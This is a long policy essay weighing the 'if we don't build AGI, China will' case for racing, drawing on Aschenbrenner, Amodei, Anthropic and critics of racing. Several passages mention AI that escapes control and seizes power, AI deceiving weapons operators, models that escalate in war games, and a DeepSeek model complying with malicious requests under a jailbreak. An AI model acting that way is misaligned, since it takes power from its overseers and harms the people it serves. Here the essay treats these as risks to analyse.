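# The "if we don't build it, China will" argument for racing to AGI, and what a Chinese lead would mean if AGI can be controlled

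## The argument and its premises

Several American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Some people want them to slow down or stop because they think the technology is dangerous. A common reply is that China would then build AGI first, and that this would be worse. Proponents of the race argument conclude that the United States should develop AGI as fast as it can.

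DMMF, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports hearing the argument in nearly every discussion of a pause, usually as the one-liner "If we don't build AGI, then China will." Politicians of both American parties make the same case. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium on AI development because the country would "lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that month that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). The Democratic senator Chris Coons feared better Chinese weapons, more cyberattacks on American industry and lasting damage to the American economy (quoted in Elgan, *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*, 2026). All three spoke of "AI"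 and did not specify what would count as winning.

### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. If the United States holds back, China will build AGI anyway, and soon enough to matter.
2. The first country to have AGI gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. If AGI can be controlled, a Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
4. Racing does not add more danger than it removes.

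So the United States should race.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If China would take decades to build AGI by itself, American restraint would delay AGI without giving up first place. If China got there first but the United States followed six months later and the gap had no lasting effects, coming second would be little more than an embarrassment. If the world would go roughly equally well under either country's lead, nobody would have a reason to hurry on China's account. And even if the first three premises hold, Americans would be wrong to race if the added risk of war or of an uncontrollable AI outweighed the harm of a Chinese lead. The first three premises work like factors in a product, so if any of them is near zero, the gain from racing nearly vanishes, however large the others are. Premise 4 concerns whether that gain outweighs the added risks.

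"Holding back" in premise 1 is also vague. It might mean a six-week delay or a twenty-year ban. A country with a six-month lead can delay for three months and still come first. Johnson was talking about a moratorium, and the claim may not hold for a short delay.

Critics reject different parts of the argument. DMMF doubts that China would build AGI, citing its trouble making advanced chips, its thin record of cutting-edge research and the difficulties that powerful AI might cause for the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP). One forum member replied that it depends on the time frame, because China very likely wouldn't build AGI within a year but probably would within a century. That is fair, and it means premise 1 depends largely on what counts as "soon enough".

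Elgan disputes the premise that the leader would gain a lasting advantage. He argues that American advances reach China quickly through open models, recruitment, theft and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). If so, faster American progress also speeds up China's. Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, believes nearly the opposite. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes with approval his reasoning that better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. Elgan and Brose disagree about how fast a lead shrinks compared with how fast it grows, which is a factual question.

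Others dispute premise 4. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) calls on Washington and Beijing to treat safety as a shared priority and stop racing for dominance. Someone can hold that view and still think a Chinese-led world would be dreadful, so showing how dreadful it would be does not refute Hyams, just as showing that racing is dangerous does not refute DMMF.

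### Aligned with whom

AI researchers often call a system "aligned" when it does what it should, but the word is misleading here because it suggests goodness. In the race argument, "aligned" can only mean obedient. A controllable AGI reliably does what those in charge of it intend, whether or not their intentions are good. If a secret police force ran such a system, the system would do secret police work well. A misaligned AI, by contrast, pursues aims its controllers did not intend.

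Premise 3 compares two governments and the developers under them. That comparison makes sense only if each side can control the AGI it builds. If nobody can control AGI, a Chinese AGI and an American one will both pursue aims that neither government chose, so it matters far less who builds it. It still matters somewhat, since a careful builder may be less likely to lose control. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people who expect AI to become strong enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances assume that the United States would still control it.

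The question is a good one, and it belongs under premise 4. Loss of control is a risk of racing, perhaps the largest, and anyone who also counts it under premise 3 counts it twice. Either side can easily make this mistake. Another forum member told DMMF that China might be the better steward of global AI safety. A critic replied by asking whether anyone on a Chinese forum could freely say the same of the United States. The first remark is about how carefully a country would build AGI and the reply is about life under its government, so both points could be true. Only the reply bears on premise 3, which is about what each country's leaders would do with an AGI that obeys them.

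Premise 2 depends on control as well, because an AGI that ignores its makers gives them no advantage.

### How large an advantage

Claims about how much the first country to build AGI would gain vary widely. The modest claim is that there is some first-mover advantage, meaning that a country gains more by having AGI before its rival than by having it later. The strongest claim is that the first country would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, superiority large enough for "complete world domination". A country with that much power could bring about lock-in, in which one set of rulers or values becomes very hard to change. People who expect an advantage this large usually think it would come from superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people in every field, which they expect to follow soon after AGI.

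Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, examined the strong version in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a spring 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, racing advocates conflate four claims: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage; that it would be good for the United States to be the first to have one; that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment; and that trying for it remains the best bet for American values even after rivals react. The second claim goes further than premise 3, because a person may think it bad for any country to dominate the world, including the United States, and still think Chinese domination much worse.

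Mateusz mainly attacks the idea that the United States can get such an advantage soon, and argues that even a much stronger country often can't impose its will on an opponent. The United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and outsiders have failed to establish contact with the people of North Sentinel Island, who live with stone-age technology. The island is a weak example, as Mateusz half concedes, because industrial countries have nothing to gain there. The wars are better evidence, but they mostly show how hard it is to remake a hostile country, and a government could benefit from a lead in AI without attempting that. Mateusz also doubts that AI will soon improve itself fast enough to produce the needed advantage. This doubt is the part of the post most vulnerable to events since 2025.

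Mateusz's more original argument concerns what happens if both countries race and neither can gain a decisive advantage. They might end up in something like the Cold War, heavily armed, with neither daring to strike and proxy wars that could grow into a large one. Or the United States might gain a useful but indecisive lead, which it would have to use before China caught up. It could attack, but it did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when it faced similar choices. It could sabotage Chinese AI with cyberattacks, but Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear program, took years to prepare, and China would be a harder target. Mateusz concludes that racing advocates have no convincing endgame.

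This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a lead in order to spread American values, and a less serious one for anyone who only wants to keep China from getting there first. But it weakens the defensive argument too, because if the United States can't gain a decisive advantage, China probably can't either. The dangers on Coons's list would remain. They are serious, but a country can recover from many of them, so they justify a smaller gamble than a decisive Chinese advantage would.

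### Three policies

Advocates use the race argument to support building faster, denying China advanced chips, and rejecting safety rules at home, but its premises support some of these policies more strongly than others.

Building faster is the conclusion as stated and needs all four premises.

Denying chips means export controls, the American and allied rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The case for them rests mostly on premises 2 and 3 (a lead is valuable, and China would use one badly) and on evidence that the controls work. It does not require anyone to accept the dangers of haste, because keeping chips out of China does not force American companies to skip safety tests. But the controls carry other dangers. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, argues that they invite retaliation, block international agreement on safety, and might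 tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips.

Chip controls are also hard to reconcile with premise 1. If they can hold China back for years, China will not have AGI soon, and the case for American haste is weaker. Someone who wants both strict controls and an all-out race has to believe that the controls slow China enough to be worthwhile but not enough to let the United States slow down. That could be true, but only if the delay falls within a narrow range.

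Rejecting safety rules is the hardest position to defend, because it requires all four premises and a fifth, that the rules would slow American developers enough to lose them the lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Opponents, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Whether it would have depends on how many weeks the tests take and how many months ahead American developers are. In September 2026, Johnson went straight from ruling out a moratorium to saying that AI companies can regulate themselves. Few safety rules amount to a moratorium, so he could be right to rule one out and still be wrong about self-regulation.

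In practice, people mix these policies. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to China learning to make its own. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants tight controls, and in 2026 he also called on AI companies to slow down. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate have the same aim, to contain China. That fairly describes Amodei's position on chips, at least.

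### How the argument reached Washington

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which drew attention in American technology and defense circles. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, has traced how American technology executives then invoked Chinese competition. That same year Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions in public money, warning American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In Senate testimony in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook cited Chinese competition to argue against restrictions on facial recognition. Alex Karp of Palantir and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, whose companies sell to the military, cited it to argue for more military AI.

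Amodei warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review contrasts this warning with his later wish to win the race.

Under President Biden, the argument influenced policy mainly through restrictions on chips. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for more AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022. According to the Cairo Review, the idea of limiting access to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, began among people worried about misuse by anyone, and narrowed to China around that time. Talk of AGI and decisive advantage spread among officials after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The best-known versions of the argument are two 2024 essays, one by Amodei and one by the former OpenAI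 researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China, then explicitly called for a race to AGI. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and a "DX" rating, which gives a project national priority with suppliers. All twelve voted for the report as a whole, which also proposed strengthening export controls. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover".

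The commissioners defined AGI as matching or exceeding people in all cognitive domains, but added that it would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. A program could therefore reach AGI in the ordinary sense without the superhuman ability that was supposed to confer the advantage. The Commission also presented premise 1 to Congress as an assumption. Mateusz notes the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that it cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

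Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment". Wang had just bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that America must win "the AI War".

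All three policies appear in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan calls for building data centers and power plants quickly ("Build, Baby, Build!"), new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and location checks on advanced chips to catch smuggling. It would also repeal rules that hinder AI and steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Although the plan is meant to win the race, it does not treat all safety work as lost time. It proposes research into how AI systems work inside and how to control them, and government testing of the most capable models for national security risks.

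The plan never mentions AGI. It says that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits, so the contest is as much for customers as for a breakthrough. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Competition for customers has no fixed end, and a country that falls behind can win some of them back. The plan therefore supports an AGI race less strongly than its talk of "global dominance" suggests.

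### Who gains from the argument

Critics charge that the argument took hold because its proponents profit from it, and Transformer offers considerable evidence. Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million, while their chief executives were warning about China. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests largely in energy, chips and data centers. When the White House asked for comments on its plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

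The reply is that a motive does not make a claim false. An arms maker may profit from a war scare and still be right about the enemy. Transformer's reporter grants that some advocates are sincere, and discloses that the publication's main funder also paid for think tanks that shaped the chip controls. Financial interests also differ among those who appeal to beating China, including Nvidia, which would make more money if the controls were lifted.

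A speaker's motive affects how far to take their word. Altman's 2017 claim was about a secret program that outsiders could not check, and listeners had good reason to discount it given what he was asking for. Brose, the president of Anduril, claims that a lost lead never comes back, but anyone can test that reasoning without trusting him.

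## The case for keeping the United States ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei have written the fullest defenses of an American lead. Both expect AI to become much more capable than the term AGI usually implies, and both fear that the Chinese government would use it to dominate other countries and make its own rule permanent. They also worry about losing control of AI, and they want a lead partly so that the United States can be careful without falling behind.

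### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner makes the case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is about superintelligence, which he expects to follow an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build better versions of themselves.

Aschenbrenner begins with military power. A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can usually make up for it elsewhere. He argues that superintelligence would be different because billions of automated scientists and engineers would speed up work on every weapon at once and compress decades of progress into a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's dug-in army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost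 20,000 to 50,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage.

The comparison leaves out how long the coalition had spent buying its weapons and training with them. An AI might design a better missile in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build thousands of them. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would do it, so his argument depends on automating manufacturing, where China is strong, as well as research.

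Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome even those. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He adds that if the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of months might be enough. All this may be possible. But a few surviving warheads could destroy several American cities, so a president would need much more confidence than against Iraq, and would have to place it in weapons that nobody had ever used in war.

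A dictator who controlled AGI could also use machines at home to watch every citizen for dissent, and could command a robotic army and police force that obeyed him perfectly. Past dictatorships ended, often through coups or revolts, but this one might not. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to preserve societies that can notice and correct their mistakes. This is more persuasive than the usual patriotic version, because someone who dislikes much of American policy can accept it. The same argument is also a reason to fear unchecked power in Washington, though he hopes the American constitutional tradition would restrain whoever held it.

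Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what the CCP intends. He argues from its record, which includes detaining a million Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang), suppressing Hong Kong and threatening to take Taiwan by force. This record is strong evidence of how the Party would treat people under its rule, but weaker evidence that it would try to conquer the world.

Aschenbrenner's last argument is that a larger lead would leave more room for safety. Keeping control of superhuman AI might require a six-month pause in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or a large share of the available compute for safety research. He argues that a country could do this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He considers a treaty fanciful while the race is close, because either side could cheat and gain a decisive advantage. He contrasts this with the 1980s, when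 the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little.

Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in its affairs. But his own objection to treaties applies to this guarantee. If the United States could easily disarm China, it could also easily break its word, and the Chinese government would foresee this. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". The United States would have to offer the deal after China had lost hope of winning but before it decided to attack, and he gives little reason to think that the timing would work out.

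### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as this report defines it.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), his first long treatment of the subject, Amodei expected AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to think that it would favor democracy or peace. He thought it could even help autocrats, who rely on propaganda and surveillance. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which democracies secure the supply of chips, build quickly and keep key equipment from their adversaries. They would then use military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive,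 until even hostile governments found it better to stop competing. If everything went well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracy's apparent victory at the collapse of the Soviet Union would last indefinitely. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark says that the policy institute RAND also uses the name "entente", and argues that the strategy would harm American security.

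In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that equality with China might not last. If both countries had powerful AI, China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses, and it has a large industrial base to build the weapons. If China couldn't get the chips, the United States and its allies would be alone in having such AI, at least for a while, and might use it to build still better AI and stay ahead. He added in a footnote that the aim was to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that everyone, including people in China, should get AI's benefits in science and medicine. Chip controls are a blunt way to pursue both aims, since the same chips can run drug research and weapons research.

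By January 2026 Amodei was more worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked those who might use AI to seize power. He put the CCP first because it combines skill in AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies came second, and the list also included AI companies. He wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI but never to use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

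In the same essay, Amodei answers people who think the danger is exaggerated. Some trust nuclear deterrence, but he replies that AI might locate submarines or deceive the people who operate the weapons, and that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment to retaliate. Others expect defenses to improve along with attacks. He agrees that they could, but only for countries with comparable AI, so he thinks this objection amounts to hoping for a balance of power. Even a stable balance could leave the world divided into blocs whose governments each repress their own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

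In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He developed the entente into a proposed formal coalition whose members would share chips, defend one another and agree not to use AI for repression. Countries less naturally aligned with the democracies could join if they met its standards. He also called for binding safety rules at home, modeled on those for aircraft, under which outside experts would test the most powerful models and the government could block dangerous ones. He was therefore deeply alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese lead but didn't accept that safety rules must give way to that concern.

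Between January and September, Amodei's view of China changed much less than his view of how urgently developers needed more time. In January he called it "fundamentally untenable" to slow the technology substantially, since authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. He allowed only a slight moderation, and only if chip controls gave democracies a buffer of a few years. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which AI improves, because progress had sped up drastically since the summer. He still believed that not building AI at all might leave it to authoritarian powers.

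Critics on both sides objected to the essay. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposed slowing down. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a marginal advantage in one model turns into military domination. I think that is a fair question. In Amodei's analogy, the Marines would win because they have rifles, artillery and ships, and he assumes that a three-year lead in AI would produce something equivalent. It might, but the analogy isn't evidence that it would. The analogy also assumes a gap of years, so we can't use it to judge a gap of six months.

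### Repression without enforcers

The most distinctive claim in this literature is that AI could free dictators from relying on people to enforce their rule. Dictators now need police, soldiers, censors and informers, any of whom may refuse an order, take a bribe or join a coup. Amodei argues that this dependence limits autocracies today, because people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". AI enforcers would have no such limits if they did what their controllers wanted, so the argument belongs to premise 3. His company, Anthropic, made the same point in its May 2026 policy paper *2028*, which ranks a CCP lead among the greatest threats to a good transition to advanced AI.

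History gives this some support. In October 1989 the East German security forces let a huge protest march go ahead in Leipzig, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open. But in Beijing that spring, when Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, the army imprisoned him and sent in other units. A regime can survive a few refusals, but it has to fear most of its enforcers refusing at once, and automating their work would remove that fear.

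Anthropic cites Xinjiang as a case of AI-enabled repression, with facial recognition, biometric records and monitored communications. But human guards and police have taken part throughout, and the Chinese government has found enough people willing to do that work. Automation would make such a system cheaper and allow the Party to extend it to many more people. It might also make the system permanent, which I think would be the worst part, because a cruel government does far more harm if it lasts a thousand years than if it lasts thirty.

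One gap in this argument is that a government can repress its own citizens without having the world's best AI. A system two years behind the American one might be good enough to read their messages and track their movements. Amodei comes close to making this point when he writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China, and when he warns about repressive blocs. If this is right, an American lead could protect Americans, and perhaps Taiwan, without doing much for the people who live under the CCP.

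To help them, the United States would have to use its lead. It could keep advanced chips out of China, though Amodei expects that to work for a few years at most, until China makes its own. The coalition could also use its superiority to "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, as he suggests in the same essay. Or democracies could supply Chinese citizens with uncensored AI that helps them organize. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines everyone having an AI as skilled at toppling dictators as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević.

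Aschenbrenner and Amodei agree about the danger but would use victory differently. Aschenbrenner's deal would guarantee noninterference, which would leave the Chinese Communist Party free to automate its rule at home. Amodei's plan offers more to people in China, and for the same reason gives their government more cause to fear an American lead.

### How quickly a lead becomes military power

Anthropic also argues in its paper that when a model gains a new ability in autonomous targeting, hacking or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls the model can field that ability in "weeks, not years". China's military, the People's Liberation Army, already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating unmanned vehicles.

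Hacking is the best example in support of this claim. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. An attacker with the model could have found the same flaws just as fast. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

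Rapid gains are harder to achieve with physical weapons. New software can make existing drones more effective within weeks if an army has the drones and trusts the software, but additional drones still have to be built. The claim about weeks therefore supports a modest version of premise 2, in which even a short lead brings real advantages in cyberwarfare. It gives little support to Aschenbrenner's version, in which the leader disarms a nuclear power, because that would take a great deal of new hardware.

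### A lead as a margin for safety

Anthropic makes Aschenbrenner's point about close races in plainer terms. If Chinese companies are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The second effect is already easy to find; opponents of the California safety bill SB 1047, for example, used this fear to argue against it.

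Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. It says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, which found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These differences are large, but they mostly concern whether members of the public can misuse a model. They are some reason to prefer an American lead, though they do not show that a close race caused the carelessness.

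A lead over China would also leave American companies racing one another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could be two years ahead of every Chinese company and still skip tests because they were only weeks ahead of or behind one another. Amodei wants a common legal framework to handle this competition within the democracies. Without something like that, no single company would feel able to use the national lead to spend more time on testing.

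An obvious objection is that these arguments support having a lead, but a country that races at full speed until the end never uses its lead for safety. If it plans to use the lead, it might as well slow down now. Aschenbrenner's answer is to save the time for when it is most useful, by "cashing in" part of the lead during the intelligence explosion.

Suppose the United States is on course to build superintelligence in 24 months and China in 36. If the Americans hurry and save six months, they can spend that time testing nearly superhuman systems and still finish in 24. The extra time to study the systems that are actually dangerous would be a real gain, though it would leave less time beforehand for safety research and for governments to prepare.

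Building faster gives the United States a longer lead only if China doesn't also reach AGI sooner. If Chinese developers copy each American advance, they too might arrive six months early, and the sprint would only bring the danger forward. Chip controls avoid this problem because they delay China without speeding up the United States. The safety argument therefore favors holding China back over building faster, and it doesn't support people who want to race to the end without stopping. I think the objection succeeds against them but fails against Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who both say they would use the extra time for safety, though that is easy to promise in advance.

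Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also think the United States would negotiate best from far ahead. Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear precedent, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that gave up the bomb. But most of those countries had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was already a nuclear power of comparable strength when it helped draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. When only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. A large lead may help bring in smaller countries, but the early nuclear record gives little reason to think it would bring in the main rival.

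### Building faster or holding China back

Within government, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants to build faster and has proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Aschenbrenner also wants to build on a huge scale, with the data centers on American soil, but he is more insistent about security. He thinks AI companies guard their secrets so poorly that China could steal the key methods or the finished AGI itself, in which case racing ahead would gain the United States little.

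Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, close to the two years that Aschenbrenner considers healthy, and expects to get it mainly by denying China compute and access to American models. In its paper, Anthropic asks the government to close loopholes in the chip controls, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and promote exports of American AI. None of these measures requires American companies to train models faster.

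Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also disagree about what winning would mean. Aschenbrenner expects a limited window, after which someone will have "irreversibly pulled away". Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and describes a continuing contest over model quality, use at home, sales abroad and the ability to keep society stable through the economic upheaval. That is a more plausible description of the present. But Anthropic also writes of a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to secure the lead and of "winning in 2028", which suggests a finish line. The two ideas are consistent only if leads in AI tend to grow, so that whoever is ahead in 2028 will probably stay ahead. Anthropic argues that they do, because better models help to build their successors, and much of its case for urgency depends on this. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses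 the company and its chief executive of treating such beliefs as articles of faith.

Anthropic also sells frontier AI, so it has an interest in the question. Curbs on Chinese rivals and on distillation protect its revenue, and export promotion would bring it customers. In January 2026 The Decoder reported that critics accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was ahead of its American competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mandatory testing would cost Anthropic money, which counts in its favor, but it would also cost smaller competitors money, and a leading company may welcome a slowdown that applies to everyone. Claims that outsiders can check, such as the bugs fixed in Firefox, therefore deserve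 more weight than Anthropic's judgment that talks with Beijing will go better once its own industry is far ahead.

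## The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself and will probably win. Many other critics of the race appeal to the interests of humanity, which a government may choose to ignore.

They say a country is racing when the wish to get AGI first drives most of what it does about advanced AI. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow developers elsewhere. They count Amodei among the racers, though the binding safety rules he proposed in 2026 fit the definition badly. They grant, for the sake of argument, that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who controls it, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. They still think that advocates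 of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits of winning and neglect the alternatives.

### What haste adds to the danger

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned AGI could seize power, or a small group could use an obedient AGI to seize it. One country could go to war to keep another from getting AGI. Rapid change could weaken one institution after another until society collapsed. Or people under competitive pressure could hand more and more decisions to AI, each step sensible by itself, until nobody could take them back.

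Research that made AI perfectly obedient would remove only the danger of misaligned AGI. It might even help a would-be dictator, who would find an obedient AGI more useful than an unreliable one. Advocates who expect technical safety research to make the race safe are therefore expecting it to solve largely political problems.

The case against racing depends on haste making these dangers worse, since an advocate of racing can answer that they come with AGI at any speed, whoever builds it. The main reason to think haste does make them worse is that societies adapt slowly. Legislatures need time to debate, and rival governments need time to reach an agreement that the loser of the race would accept. Better AI can't speed all of this up. A racing country also keeps its research secret, which makes public debate harder.

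Racing can also make technical safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI a developer has built with the most capable AI it could handle safely. Much safety research consists of tests that show when the first is about to exceed the second. These tests are useful only if the developer then stops, and in a race it may feel unable to.

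Race advocates reply that slowing AI would also slow safety research, because researchers need to study powerful AI and will soon need its help with their work. This is partly true, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't deny it. But they argue that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of models before a stronger one arrives. They accept that a country could make up the loss by doubling its spending on safety research, but they expect competition to pull people and computing power away from it.

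They write most about nuclear war. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without crossing any recognized nuclear red line, and might disable the systems a government needs to order a retaliation. Commanders who relied on AI advice would have less time to think, and a 2024 experiment they cite found that language models of the time had a worrying tendency to escalate. The submarine-finding sensors that Aschenbrenner lists as a benefit of winning would give the government that owns the submarines a reason to keep its missiles ready for immediate launch, perhaps even if the sensors didn't work.

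Security scholars disagree about how likely this is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes both pessimists and optimists. Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make the world more stable, and James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that would protect a nuclear arsenal. If Fearon is right, the danger is that governments will wrongly believe their weapons are vulnerable, which is a smaller danger because evidence could correct the belief.

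### What the winner would get

Advocates of racing often picture a level of capability at which an AI's owner can dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be more gradual. An AI at level 30 might allow a country to dominate rivals stuck at level 15 without giving it much power over a rival at level 29. In that case, the winner would have to be far ahead to dominate its rivals. Rivals can prevent that by stealing models or sabotaging data centers, and few AI companies could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

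Supporters of racing usually answer that an intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an explosion would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the resulting AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. This makes the advantage less likely, but a government that expected to keep control would still want it.

These two arguments are in some tension, because a rival has less reason to start a war over first place if it brings no decisive advantage. But they can work together as a dilemma, since the contest is very dangerous if the prize is huge and isn't worth much danger if the prize is small. The advocate's best reply is that the prize is somewhere in between, such as a few years of superiority in cyberwarfare and intelligence. That would be valuable, but probably not enough for anyone to bomb a nuclear power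 over it. An advocate who takes this position has to give up the claim that nothing else matters, and with it the case for accepting almost any risk.

### If the other side races anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want governments to cooperate on safety research, misuse prevention and rules for testing instead of racing. If the danger is great enough, they also want a joint halt with inspections. They are undecided about threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, because doing so could itself lead to war.

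They also reject the usual picture of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. They think each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. This conclusion depends on how they weigh the risks and benefits, and someone who weighs them differently will arrive at a different game.

Even in their version, a country does better by racing than by standing still while its rival races. They decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is certain to. American racing could persuade China that it must race, and American restraint would make Chinese racing less likely.

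The strongest answer is that a government doesn't need to be certain that China would press on even if the United States held back. If American officials thought the chance was 80%, restraint would look like a bad bet unless it greatly reduced that chance. China is not obviously racing toward superintelligence now, which favors restraint, but its plans could change faster than the United States could rebuild a lost lead.

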